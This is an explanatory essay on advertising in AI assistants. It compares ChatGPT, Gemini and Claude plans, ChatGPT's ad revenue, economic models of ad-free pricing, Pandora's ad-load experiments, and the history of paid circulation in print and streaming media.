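# Do paid AI subscriptions remove advertiser influence, or do they identify valuable audiences?

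## Which AI plans carry ads and what payment is said to buy

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, write text and, increasingly, run errands such as booking a table or buying shoes. The companies behind them earn money from monthly subscriptions, business contracts, developer fees and, in some cases, advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans. Subscribers to those plans don't see ads, but advertisers may still influence the service they get.

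A *sponsor* is any third party whose payments to the AI company could depend on what users see, choose or buy. This includes advertisers and shops that pay the company a commission on sales. *Sponsor influence* is a change that a sponsor's payment causes in an assistant's answers or actions, whether or not an ad appears. An *ad-supported plan* is any plan, free or paid, that may show the user ads, and an *ad-free plan* shows none. "Ad-free" refers only to whether ads appear, so an assistant on an ad-free plan could still recommend a hotel chain because the chain pays the AI company.

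### Four things a subscription might remove

Ad exposure is the easy one to check. A subscriber can look at the screen and see whether there are sponsored listings on it.

Sponsor influence on an answer is much harder to spot than an ad. If someone asks for a good mattress and the assistant names a brand, the reader can't tell from the reply whether money influenced the choice. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* promises *answer independence*, meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The promise covers every plan, including the free one, so according to OpenAI, a subscription does not buy independent answers, because free users already have them. If the promise ever failed, subscribers could not tell from the absence of ads whether the failure had reached the paid plans too.

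ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads based on the topic and apparent intent of the current chat. For users who leave personalisation on, it also uses past chats and saved memories. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats. On a plan without ads, conversations aren't used to choose ads, but the absence of ads doesn't limit their other commercial uses.

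The last of the four is the company's incentive to please advertisers. A firm with a large advertising business has this incentive whether or not a particular user pays for a subscription. It can influence decisions that affect every user, such as how a model should respond when someone asks what to buy, or which shops to build into the product.

### The plans in December 2026

Ads may appear on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro or the plans for organisations (Business, Enterprise and Edu). OpenAI also excludes ads from accounts it believes belong to people under 18, from conversations about health, mental health or politics, and from Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory. In the United States, Go costs $8 a month and Plus costs $20, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026). OpenAI's *About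 ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists Pro at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

Free users can turn off ads in the settings, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, don't have this option. To avoid ads, they must either upgrade to Plus or cancel and return to Free, where they can turn ads off. Their subscription buys more capacity instead. According to MacRumors, Go launched worldwide with a longer memory and ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free plan.

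Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, which is separate from its standalone assistant, the Gemini app. Google announced new ad formats for AI Mode in May in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). The same month, MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) described a paid listing, tagged "Sponsored", among the unpaid recommendations in the middle of an AI-written answer, whereas OpenAI's standard ad appears below the answer. In late October, Google said it would bring AI Mode ads to ten more markets, according to Rijo's *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (2026).

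The Gemini app had no ads as of spring 2026, but Google had already become more open to them. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters at Davos that there were no plans for ads in Gemini. Within months, Nick Fox, a senior vice-president, told *WIRED* that Google was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, then told investors that an ad format that works in AI Mode could move to the app, Android Authority (2026) reported.

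Google's subscriptions differ mainly in storage and in which models they include. *Google AI Plus Just Got A Welcomed Upgrade* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that Google cut the price of AI Plus in June from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and doubled its storage. AI Pro costs $19.99 a month and AI Ultra $99.99. *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google would restrict its stronger Pro models to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers from 13 November, in both the Gemini app and AI Mode. Part of what an AI Pro subscriber pays for is therefore a better model in a search product where Google sells ads.

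Anthropic's position is the simplest. In February, it announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay ad-free, that advertisers would not influence its responses, and that those responses would not include product placements the user had not asked for. The commitment does not depend on whether the user pays. Anthropic also said that if it needed to revisit this approach, it would be open about why.

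| Product and plan | US price per month | Ads | How a user can avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Yes | Accept lower limits, or move to Plus or Pro |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Yes | Move to Plus or Pro, or return to Free and accept lower limits |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | No | |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | No | |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | Plans for organisations | No | |
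| Google AI Mode | Free; AI Pro ($19.99) and AI Ultra ($99.99) add stronger models | Yes | Use another product |
| Gemini app | Free; paid plans at $4.99, $19.99 and $99.99 | None as of spring 2026; Google open to them | |
| Claude | Free and paid plans | No | |

### ChatGPT's first ten months of advertising

OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, the day it made its Go plan available worldwide. Six weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had stopped work on ads in an internal "code red" order, according to the trade site PPC Land. The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States, as OpenAI announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The first advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, which kept small firms out. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool that let any American business sign up to buy ads.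 It was then aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

ChatGPT's advertising revenue grew quickly. OpenAI reports it as an annualised run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. The rate passed $100 million within six weeks of the ads' launch. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which OpenAI published on 31 August, announced that it had reached $1 billion. In early December Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) rightly cautioned that a rate measured during a shopping peak can overstate a full year's revenue.

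These annualized rates can also make ad revenue sound larger than it is. If ChatGPT's ads had earned at the August rate from February through August, at the $2 billion rate from September through November, and at the $3 billion rate in December, they would have brought in about $1.3 billion in 2026, roughly half the year's target. The real total is probably lower because the rate was climbing the whole time. Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's business for now, as the company expects about $35 billion in total revenue in 2026. But its 2030 advertising goal is nearly three times that amount.

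The audience for ads grew along with the revenue. OpenAI took ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, and to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the addition of 31 European countries, still only on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has said during the expansion that its measures of user trust held up, but it did not publish them.

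What advertisers pay for has also changed, and this matters more for sponsor influence than the number of countries does. At launch they paid for views, but by the end of August most campaigns either paid by the click or used bids tuned to an outcome, such as a purchase. Advertisers can place a "pixel" on their own websites, which is code that reports what visitors do there, and OpenAI can use those reports to measure and improve a campaign. They can also use custom audiences, which in online advertising usually means groups the advertiser defines, often from its own customer lists. When a company sells clicks and purchases instead of views, it has a stake in what the user does after the ad appears.

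The ads have stayed fairly plain. The usual ad is a single labelled unit under the reply, which may hold one or more images. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a second format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Several images from one advertiser appear while ChatGPT creates a picture the user has asked for, and they disappear when the picture is ready. In August, the company had said it would look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. Native ads generally take the form of the material around them. OpenAI has not said what that would look like in a chat, and it continues to promise that ads will stay separate from answers.

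### Two answers

The argument for subscriptions is that a company has to satisfy whoever pays it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would go through likely causes, such as stress or habits, while one with advertising would also weigh whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic concedes that helping and selling often coincide, but says users cannot tell when they do not. It adds that even ads kept separate from the answers reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, and that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

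Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts. In February it ran a Super Bowl commercial against its rival's ad plans, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users*. It argues from incentives and offers no measurements. Its point about time spent is also weaker than it looks, because people who open an app every day are less likely to cancel, so a company that sells subscriptions benefits from habitual use too. Its argument about sponsors is stronger. If nobody pays the company based on which mattress a user buys, the company has no such reason to prefer one mattress to another. But this has to be true of the whole company, and Anthropic expects Claude to make purchases for people, on which it could earn commissions.

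OpenAI also defends subscriptions without ads, but it sells ads to pay for everyone else. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) quotes Friar telling an audience at Davos in January that the company's mission was not for "the benefit of humanity who can pay". This is a serious point, and Anthropic's reply (smaller models for free users, discounts for nonprofits, perhaps cheaper plans) is more modest in scale than a free service for a billion people. But selling ads means that OpenAI serves advertisers as well as Plus subscribers, and their interests are not the same.

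The opposite answer is that subscriptions identify a valuable audience. Somebody who spends $20 a month on software, let alone $500, has shown that they have money, a use for the product and a working payment card, which is what advertisers look for. An ad-free plan removes these people from the audience advertisers can reach, and those who remain are, on average, less able to buy. As the ad business grows, the company gives up more revenue by not showing ads to subscribers. On this view, it will eventually sell advertisers access to them and use *audience certification*, in which a seller of advertising offers payment as proof that an audience has money and is attentive.

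Among the assistants so far, Go comes closest to this, because people pay for it and it carries ads. Google moved from "no plans" for ads to "not ruling them out" within months, which suggests that a denial may not last long. OpenAI's 2030 goal suggests the same. To raise its ad revenue from $3 billion to $100 billion, OpenAI needs some mix of more users, more ads per user and higher prices per ad, and advertisers would probably pay most to reach people on the plans it has closed to ads.

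However, as of December, OpenAI has kept Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise ad-free, as it said it would when it launched Go worldwide, while its ad business has grown from nothing to a $3 billion pace. Americans who bought Go at its launch could know that ads were coming, because OpenAI announced the plan and the ads on the same day. There is also no evidence that OpenAI sells advertisers access to its Plus or Pro subscribers. For now, the claim that paid AI subscriptions identify valuable audiences is a forecast, based mostly on what newspapers, magazines and television did with their own paying audiences.

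Both answers can be true of the same company at different times. A subscription fee best protects subscribers from advertiser influence when it is worth more to the company than what advertisers would pay to reach them, and when the company sees no way to collect both.

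## How companies price ad-free and ad-supported plans together

Suppose an AI company has a free plan with ads and an ad-free plan that costs $10 a month. A wealthy user would pay the $10 to avoid ads, but she would still use the service with them. If advertisers would pay $6 a month to reach her, the company earns $4 more by selling her the ad-free plan. If they would pay $12, it earns $2 more by showing her ads, so it has a reason to drop the ad-free plan or raise its price until she switches to the free one. The company therefore gains from keeping her ad-free only if her payment exceeds its *forgone ad revenue*, the amount it could earn by showing her ads.

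When a subscription also buys other things, a company can earn more by showing ads even if the full fee exceeds the ad revenue, because only part of the fee pays for avoiding ads. Suppose a user would pay $30 for a better model without ads and $20 for that model with them, so avoiding ads is worth $10 to her. If ads earn $12, the company makes $32 by charging her $20 and showing them, but only $30 by charging the full price and showing none.

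### Ji, Xu and Feng's model of a menu of plans

A company doesn't know what each user would pay to avoid ads, so it offers a few plans and lets people choose. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) work out which plans an AI company with no competitors would offer to maximize profit.

Each user has a type θ between 0 and 1, which measures how much she would pay for one more unit of quality. Quality stands for anything that takes computing power, such as a stronger model, longer reasoning or more messages. A plan combines a quality q, an ad intensity α from 0 (no ads) to 1 (as many as the product can hold), and a price T.

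Ads make the service worth less to the user. Its *effective quality* is q(1 − δα), where δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads removes. If δ is 0.6, a user who sees the full load gets 40% of the quality the company supplies. The loss might come from a sponsored recommendation that suits her less well, from lower trust in the answers, or from withholding details she doesn't want used for advertising. Her gain from a plan is θq(1 − δα) − T, and she picks the plan with the largest gain, or leaves if every plan costs more than it is worth to her.

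The company spends q²/2 on computing for each user, so each improvement in quality costs more than the last. Its ad revenue per user is λqα + r̄(α − α²/2). The first term grows with quality because a more capable assistant can learn more about what a user wants to buy. The second term doesn't depend on quality, and each additional ad adds less to it.

The company also has to worry about people switching down. If it improves a cheap plan, some users of the expensive plan will find the cheap one good enough, and it must cut the expensive plan's price to keep them. Economists account for this with the *virtual value* of a user:

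v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users whose type is θ or lower, and f(θ) is the density of users at θ. The first term is what a user of type θ would pay for a little more quality. The fraction is the revenue the company loses, per user of type θ, from charging all higher types less.

Ji and colleagues mostly work with uniform types, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally common. Then F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so the virtual value is 2θ − 1. This gives 0.4 for a user at 0.7 and −0.2 for a user at 0.4. The second value is negative because serving that user would cost the company more in discounts to others than she would pay. A company that sells only subscriptions therefore supplies quality 2θ − 1 to the upper half of users and nothing to the lower half, even though the lower half would pay something and a basic service would cost very little to run.

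### Who gains and who loses when ads arrive

Advertising makes some of those users worth serving. For each type, the company now picks the quality and ad intensity that maximise

(2θ − 1)q(1 − δα) + λqα + r̄(α − α²/2) − q²/2.

The company does best by showing a full load of ads to everyone in the lower half. The ads bring in money and, by making the cheap plan worse, discourage people from choosing it over a better plan they would pay more for. The company supplies users in the lower half with quality (2θ − 1)(1 − δ) + λ whenever that number is above zero. If λ were zero, these users would get nothing useful even with ads, so ads widen access only if better service makes the ads more valuable.

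The table below compares the menu with what the same company would offer if it sold only subscriptions. It assumes δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.15, one set of values Ji and colleagues use to illustrate the model.

| Users, from least to most keen on quality | Share of users | Ads | Service compared with subscriptions only | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ up to 0.25 | 25% | Full load | Still nothing useful | No change |
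| θ from 0.25 to 0.67 | 42% | Full load | Higher quality before the loss from ads | Gains |
| θ from 0.67 to 0.85 | 18% | Some | Lower quality | Loses |
| θ above 0.85 | 15% | None | The same | Loses, through a higher price |

The second row includes people who both pay a fee and see ads, as ChatGPT Go subscribers do. For example, a user at θ = 0.5 pays 0.03 for a service worth 0.04 to her, whereas with subscriptions alone she would have no service.

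The last row shows a surprising result: the most eager subscribers pay more, even though they get the same quality as before and see no ads. Their price depends on how attractive the next plan down is. That plan now has ads and lower quality, so the company no longer needs to offer them such a good deal to stop them switching. With these values, the price for the most eager user rises from 0.75 to about 0.79, or 5%, and the price for the least eager user who still sees no ads rises 8%. The increase is r̄/4, so ad-free subscribers pay more as impressions become more valuable to advertisers.

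In this example, the ad-free users together lose about two and a half times what the users in the second row gain, before counting the losses of those in the third row. Users as a whole are therefore worse off, even though more of them have a useful assistant. Ji and colleagues prove that the total of users' gains and the company's profit still rises, because the higher subscription fees only move money from subscribers to the company.

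OpenAI's prices don't show this pattern yet. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when OpenAI announced its ads in January, and it still does. But OpenAI changes its models and usage limits often, so a steady price is weak evidence either way.

### Why a limit on ads can beat a ban

Ji and colleagues find that when ads leave users worse off overall, a moderate limit on ads can help users more than a ban. In their example (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r̄ = 0.18), a full load of ads destroys nine-tenths of the service's value. *Consumer surplus*, the total users gain after paying, is 0.032 with no limit on ads, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 when a rule caps ad intensity at 0.78.

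At that limit, a user on the cheapest plans keeps about 30% of the quality the company supplies instead of 10%. This makes those plans better alternatives to the expensive ones, so the company has to treat its premium subscribers better too. Advertising still earns enough to pay for service to the lower half of users, who would lose that service under a ban. A very tight limit can be worse for consumers than either a looser limit or a ban, because it removes most of the funding and leaves some of the harm. In this example, consumer surplus falls as the limit tightens below 0.78, then partly recovers as it approaches a ban.

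This shows that a moderate limit can be best when ads are very harmful. Where some users still get no useful service, as in the table above, adding a slight limit makes users worse off than having none. A regulator would need to know how much harm ads do and how much of the free service they fund. Ji and colleagues chose their values for illustration and did not estimate them from a company's data.

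### When the ad-free plan disappears

In the model, the company offers an ad-free plan as long as λ + r̄ is smaller than δ. As with the $10 user, the choice depends on whether ads would earn more than they take off the price. Here, δ is how much the first ads would reduce the price the keenest user is willing to pay, and λ + r̄ is how much those ads would earn. In the table's example, δ is 0.6 and λ + r̄ is 0.35. If λ + r̄ rises above δ, even the keenest user sees some ads.

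Advertisers may also pay extra to reach keen, high-spending users. Ji and colleagues model this as a premium that grows with θ. In the same example, the company keeps the ad-free plan only if that premium stays below 0.25 for the keenest user. Since a subscription helps to identify such users, subscribing could itself raise the ad revenue the company gives up by not showing them ads, which their payment has to exceed.

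Cheaper computing has the opposite effect. If the cost of quality halves in the example, the share of users who see no ads grows from 15% to 22%. Ads do more damage when the service is better, so the company removes them from more plans. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, because the remaining ads appear in more useful conversations. But if ad revenue depends very strongly on quality, and the company can't raise quality above some ceiling, all users get the same plan, with the best model and a full load of ads. In a version with three groups of users, that plan is free.

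### What the model leaves out

The model has only one company, whereas in reality a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who dislikes a change can move to a rival such as Claude. Ji and colleagues test a rough substitute for competition by making the company give some weight to its users' gains. Most of the pattern holds, including higher prices for ad-free users when ads become more profitable. But they acknowledge that they don't model rivals that respond to one another's prices.

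They also use a single number, θ, for both how much a user values quality and how much ads bother her. This leaves out people like a programmer who needs the best model but ignores the ads beneath its answers. If there are many such people, companies have more reason to both charge them and show them ads.

The model's most important omission is hidden influence. When α is zero, the user loses nothing to advertising, so an ad-free plan is free of sponsor influence by definition. Ji and colleagues also assume that the company delivers exactly the plans it posts, though they acknowledge that users may find sponsored responses hard to monitor. Without that assumption, the company may be able to collect both the $10 and the ad revenue, because a subscriber who can't tell that a hotel chain's payment has changed her answers will keep paying. Forgone ad revenue then measures how much a company could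 gain by secretly breaking its promise, as well as by openly adding ads.

### Earlier theories of paying to remove ads

In *Paying to Remove Advertisements*, Tåg (2009) examines what happens when the owner of a free, ad-funded product adds a paid version without ads. The owner weighs the new subscription revenue against the advertising revenue it loses on those who pay. Adding the paid version also gives the owner a reason to put more ads in the free one, because that pushes more people to pay.

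Tåg's model has one number for how much ads annoy users and another for how much advertisers profit from a sale. When the two are equal, introducing the paid version increases the quantity of ads from half to two-thirds of its maximum. A third of users pay, and the owner's profit rises by about 19%. Those who stay on the free version are worse off because they see more ads. Those who pay are also worse off as a group, because the price is more than it was worth to them to avoid the original, smaller quantity of ads. However, the ninth of all users who mind ads most are better off.

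OpenAI added ads to a product that already had subscriptions, so Ji and colleagues' comparison fits it better than Tåg's, which fits Google, whose search engine had ads long before it had subscribers. In both models, the company gains by making the cheaper plan less pleasant than it would otherwise be. Tåg offers only anecdotal support. One example, from an earlier paper by Prasad, Mahajan and Bronnenberg (2003), is the technology site Slashdot, which increased its ads when it began charging to remove them. Prasad and colleagues' own model has two kinds of users, and they found that offering two versions with different prices and amounts of advertising was usually most profitable.

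Tåg assumes that the paid version has no ads. Lin (2020), in *Two-Sided Price Discrimination by Media Platforms*, instead lets the company choose how many ads each group sees. An ad-free version is then an extreme case, which arises when ads are very annoying or the advertised products are worth little. If users find ads only mildly annoying and sometimes useful, those who pay the most may see more ads than everyone else. Lin suggests that this may be why the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* sell subscriptions that come with more advertising, since a newspaper reader can skip an ad more easily than someone watching a video.

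Lin also explains how selling two versions helps a company sell advertising. Once users have sorted themselves by what they pay, the company can offer advertisers the high-paying group, the low-paying group or both, at different prices. If advertisers earn more from high-paying users, the company shows those users more ads, and the difference between the two versions shrinks and can disappear. An AI company that put a single labelled ad below each answer would be closer to Lin's newspaper than to a video service with unskippable commercials, so ads on its paid plan would be more plausible than if every ad interrupted the user.

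### The Pandora experiment

These theories depend on how people respond when a service carries more ads. The best evidence comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that offered free listening with audio ads and an ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners, from June 2014 to April 2016.

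Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups, each with 1% of its audience, and a control group with 10%. The nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, averaging 1, 1.5 or 2 ads each. Each listener stayed in the same group throughout. Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot, and it changed the ads only in its mobile apps, so the number of ads people heard differed less between groups than planned. The lightest group heard 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest 5.0.

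One more ad per hour cut listening time by about 2.1%, mostly because people listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. Shorter sessions accounted for little of the drop. The full effect took more than a year to appear, and after a month or two it was only about a third of its final size.

More ads led some Pandora listeners to subscribe, but not many. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners who had a subscription at the end of the study by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Pandora therefore lost more than two listeners for each subscriber it gained. Averaged across all listeners, the new subscriptions brought in less than one cent per person a month. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

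Because Pandora assigned the groups at random, these results are much more reliable than a comparison of people who happened to hear different numbers of ads. Goli and colleagues tried such comparisons on the same service, and the results wrongly suggested that more ads reduce subscriptions. Their agreement with Pandora kept them from publishing a full analysis of costs and benefits, so the experiment doesn't show which ad load was most profitable.

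A later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users tested showing each person a different number of ads. In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024) used machine learning to predict who would respond to more ads by subscribing. Showing more ads to those people and fewer to others could raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits, though it might leave users worse off. An AI company could do the same with far more information, because its users tell it about their work, their plans and sometimes their income.

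### Would AI users pay to avoid ads?

There is no comparable experiment on an AI assistant, only surveys. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes a poll of 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools in the United States, Britain and Canada, taken in the week that ChatGPT's ads began. In the poll, 83% said they would keep using free plans despite ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester did not weight the sample to match the population, and people often misjudge what they will do. Still, more respondents expected to tolerate ads than to pay, which is consistent with Pandora's experience, where most listeners put up with more ads and few paid to avoid them.

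Some users may respond to ads by using less personalisation, which subscriber counts would not show. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by the research firm Zappi, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Those users would get less helpful answers, and advertisers would learn less about them.

Neither survey asked how much people would pay to avoid ads, and ChatGPT's prices don't show it either. The extra $12 a month for Plus over Go also buys more capability, and someone who cares only about ads can avoid them for free by accepting lower limits on the free plan. Much of what Plus subscribers pay is therefore probably for the better service.

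### How much ChatGPT gives up by not showing ads to subscribers

OpenAI's ad revenue per user is still tiny. In early December, EconoTimes reported annualised ad revenue of $3 billion. Divided among the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI announced in October, that is $2.50 per user a year, or 21 cents a month. Based on the figures OpenAI published in August, it was at most 8 cents a month.

That average is too low for the people who see ads, because it also counts the many ChatGPT users who are on ad-free plans, have turned ads off, are too young to be shown ads or live in countries without them. OpenAI hasn't published how many users see ads, but the calculation is easy to repeat with different guesses.

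| Share of weekly users who see ads | Ad revenue per person per year | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.50 | $0.21 |
| 50% | $5 | $0.42 |
| 25% | $10 | $0.83 |
| 10% | $25 | $2.08 |

Even in the last row, a $20 subscription brings in almost ten times as much as ads. Average ad revenue per person would match it only if the whole $3 billion came from 12.5 million people, about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

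Advertisers would probably pay more than average to reach Plus subscribers, who may also use ChatGPT more than most people. At the launch ad price of $60 per thousand views, a subscriber would have to see about 333 ads a month, or 11 a day, to bring in $20. That is a lot for most people but not for someone who works with ChatGPT all day. Just under seven ads a day would cover the $12 price difference between Go and Plus.

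A mature advertising business can earn far more per person than ChatGPT does now. In the final quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published a regional figure for Facebook, it earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, or roughly $23 a month. Holiday advertising raises fourth-quarter revenue, but that figure is in the same range as the price of a Plus subscription. If ChatGPT's ads ever earned as much from each American user, keeping ads off Plus would cost OpenAI more than the subscription brings in.

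Its own target of $100 billion a year in advertising revenue in 2030 points in that direction. That would be about $7 a month for each of today's weekly users, or $14 if half of them saw ads. But eMarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) compared that target with its forecast that advertisers will spend only $5.41 billion on all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. ChatGPT's advertising has tripled since then, so the forecast may prove too low, but reaching the target would still require a very different business from today's.

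OpenAI could also keep the price of Plus at $20 and add ads. Suppose the ads earned $2 a month from each subscriber, about ten times the current average. OpenAI would earn less than it does now if more than 9% of subscribers left altogether, or if more than about 14% moved to Go. These figures ignore the cost of serving subscribers and the revenue from ads on Go. At today's ad prices, adding ads to Plus is a poor bet, since subscribers can easily move to an ad-free rival. If ads earned $10 a month from each subscriber, OpenAI could lose a third of them and break even. A short trial might make the move look safer than it is, because Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra ads.

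## How paying audiences have been counted and sold to advertisers

The calculations so far compare a subscriber's fee with the revenue from ads she doesn't see. Newspapers and magazines usually collected both subscription fees and ad revenue. Advertisers paid more to reach readers who had bought a copy, because buying it showed that they wanted it and could afford it. This is audience certification, which American publishers practised long before software was sold by subscription.

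### Cheap postage for genuine subscribers

The Post Office Act of 1879 made payment a legal test of whether people wanted a publication. The Act put newspapers and magazines in the second of four mail classes, at two cents a pound. Circulars and most other printed matter went third class, at one cent for every two ounces, or eight cents a pound. In 1885 Congress halved the second-class rate, so a circular then cost eight times as much to post as a magazine of the same weight.

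To qualify for the cheap postal rate, a periodical had to appear at least four times a year and carry public information or cover literature, science, the arts or a particular industry. It also needed "a legitimate list of subscribers". The Act excluded publications designed mainly for advertising, but other periodicals could carry as many ads as they liked. It also excluded publications that were given away or sold at "nominal rates". Congress wanted to subsidise reading matter, not sales catalogues, and a postal official could check a list of paying subscribers more easily than judge the merit of the articles.

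The rule gave publishers a reason to inflate their lists. The *Woman's Magazine* of St. Louis charged ten cents a year and claimed a circulation of more than a million. In 1907 the Post Office decided that much of the list wasn't genuine and withdrew the magazine's cheap postal rate. Five years later, Congress required daily newspapers that used second-class mail to publish sworn figures for their average paid circulation.

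### What counted as a paid copy

Advertisers wanted honest circulation figures because they paid according to how many copies a newspaper or magazine sold. For most of the nineteenth century, they had to rely on the publisher's own claims. From 1869, the advertising agent George Rowell published a directory with his own estimates, which publishers often disputed.

In 1914, advertisers, agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations, now the Alliance for Audited Media. Its auditors checked publishers' circulation claims against their records. For most of the twentieth century, the bureau counted a copy as *paid circulation* only if the reader had paid at least half the normal price. It limited how long a publisher could keep counting subscribers after their subscriptions lapsed. It also reported bulk sales and subscriptions sold with gifts separately, so advertisers could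 see how hard a publisher had pushed to get its readers.

The bureau relaxed the price rule in stages from 2001, as print sales fell. By 2010 a copy sold for one cent could count as paid. That kept the totals up, but paying a cent is almost no evidence that the buyer has money or will read the paper.

Paid copies were so valuable for selling advertising that some newspapers overstated their sales even though they were audited. In 2004 *Newsday*, a Long Island daily, and its Spanish-language sister paper *Hoy* admitted doing so, and their owner, Tribune Company, set aside about $90 million to settle with advertisers.

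### Why advertisers paid more for bought copies

Suppose a magazine costs $1 a copy to print and post, and subscribers pay 60 cents. It carries 40 pages of ads, and each page earns $20 per thousand copies, so the ads bring in 80 cents a copy and the publisher makes 40 cents. If the publisher gave the magazine away, advertisers would be unsure whether anyone opened it and might pay only $10 a page per thousand copies. The ads would then bring in 40 cents a copy, and the publisher would lose 60 cents. Charging readers therefore earns the publisher $1 more per copy, with 60 cents coming from the subscription and 40 cents from higher ad prices.

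Publishers have sold copies cheaply in order to sell ads. In 1893 Frank Munsey cut the price of his magazine from 25 cents to 10, and within two years its circulation had risen from about 40,000 to half a million. American magazines later promised advertisers a minimum circulation, the *rate base*, and compensated them if sales fell short. A publisher at risk of falling short could sell subscriptions at a loss to make up the difference.

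In 1968 the owner of the *Saturday Evening Post* cut its subscription list from about 6.8 million to 3 million, keeping readers in the places that advertisers most wanted to reach. Millions of the people dropped had paid for the magazine and wanted to keep reading it, but what advertisers would pay to reach them didn't cover printing and postage. The *Post* still closed early the next year.

Publishers have also shown advertisers that an audience is valuable without charging readers. Many trade magazines are free to people with particular jobs, such as hospital purchasing managers, who fill in a form to qualify. From 1931 a separate audit body, later known as BPA Worldwide, checked the lists of qualified readers. To a maker of hospital beds, a purchasing manager's free copy is worth more than a copy that a student bought. Payment is most useful as evidence of an audience's value when the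 publisher knows little else about its readers.

Many publishers that charge readers still earn a second income from advertising. The New York Times Company earned about $1.8 billion from subscribers in 2024 and $506 million from advertisers. Publishers' advertising kits, the brochures they give to potential advertisers, commonly list readers' household income, education and job titles.

Streaming services also sell advertisers the attention of paying subscribers. In May 2025 Netflix told advertisers that its plan with ads, which carries a monthly fee, reached 94 million people a month, and that American members on the plan watched for an average of 41 hours a month. Amy Reinhard, its head of advertising, said members paid as much attention to ads in the middle of a show as to the show itself. Netflix was describing its own product to buyers, so the attention claim needs independent support.

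### How ads entered cable, satellite radio and streaming

The newer paid media began with different promises about advertising, and some made none.

| Service | Original position | Change | US price of avoiding ads | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television | No general promise; some channels had no ads | Nickelodeon took ads from 1984 and AMC interrupted films with them from about 2002 | No ad-free version of the standard package | Roughly $7 billion at Warner Bros. Discovery's networks in 2024 |
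| Satellite radio | Sirius had no commercials on its music channels; XM had none on about half | XM removed them in 2004; the merged company added a cheap plan with ads in 2025 | A dearer plan, which removes ads from music only | About $1.8 billion at Sirius XM in 2024, mostly from Pandora and podcasts |
| Netflix | No ads | Cheaper plan with ads from November 2022 | $17.99 a month, against $7.99 with ads, as of January 2025 | Over $1.5 billion in 2025 |
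| Prime Video | "Commercial-free" in 2011 | Ads by default from January 2024 | An extra $2.99 a month at the time of the change | Not published; Amazon's whole ad business earned about $69 billion in 2025 |

The first American cable systems, in the late 1940s, were built to carry ordinary broadcast stations, commercials included, to towns with poor reception. Yet people often remember cable as a service that promised no ads and later added them. In 1981 *The New York Times* noted a widespread public impression that viewers' fees would mostly pay for cable, though nobody had conceived it as television without commercials. The impression had some basis, because several early channels ran without ads. Nickelodeon, a children's channel that opened in 1979, at first relied on fees from cable companies.

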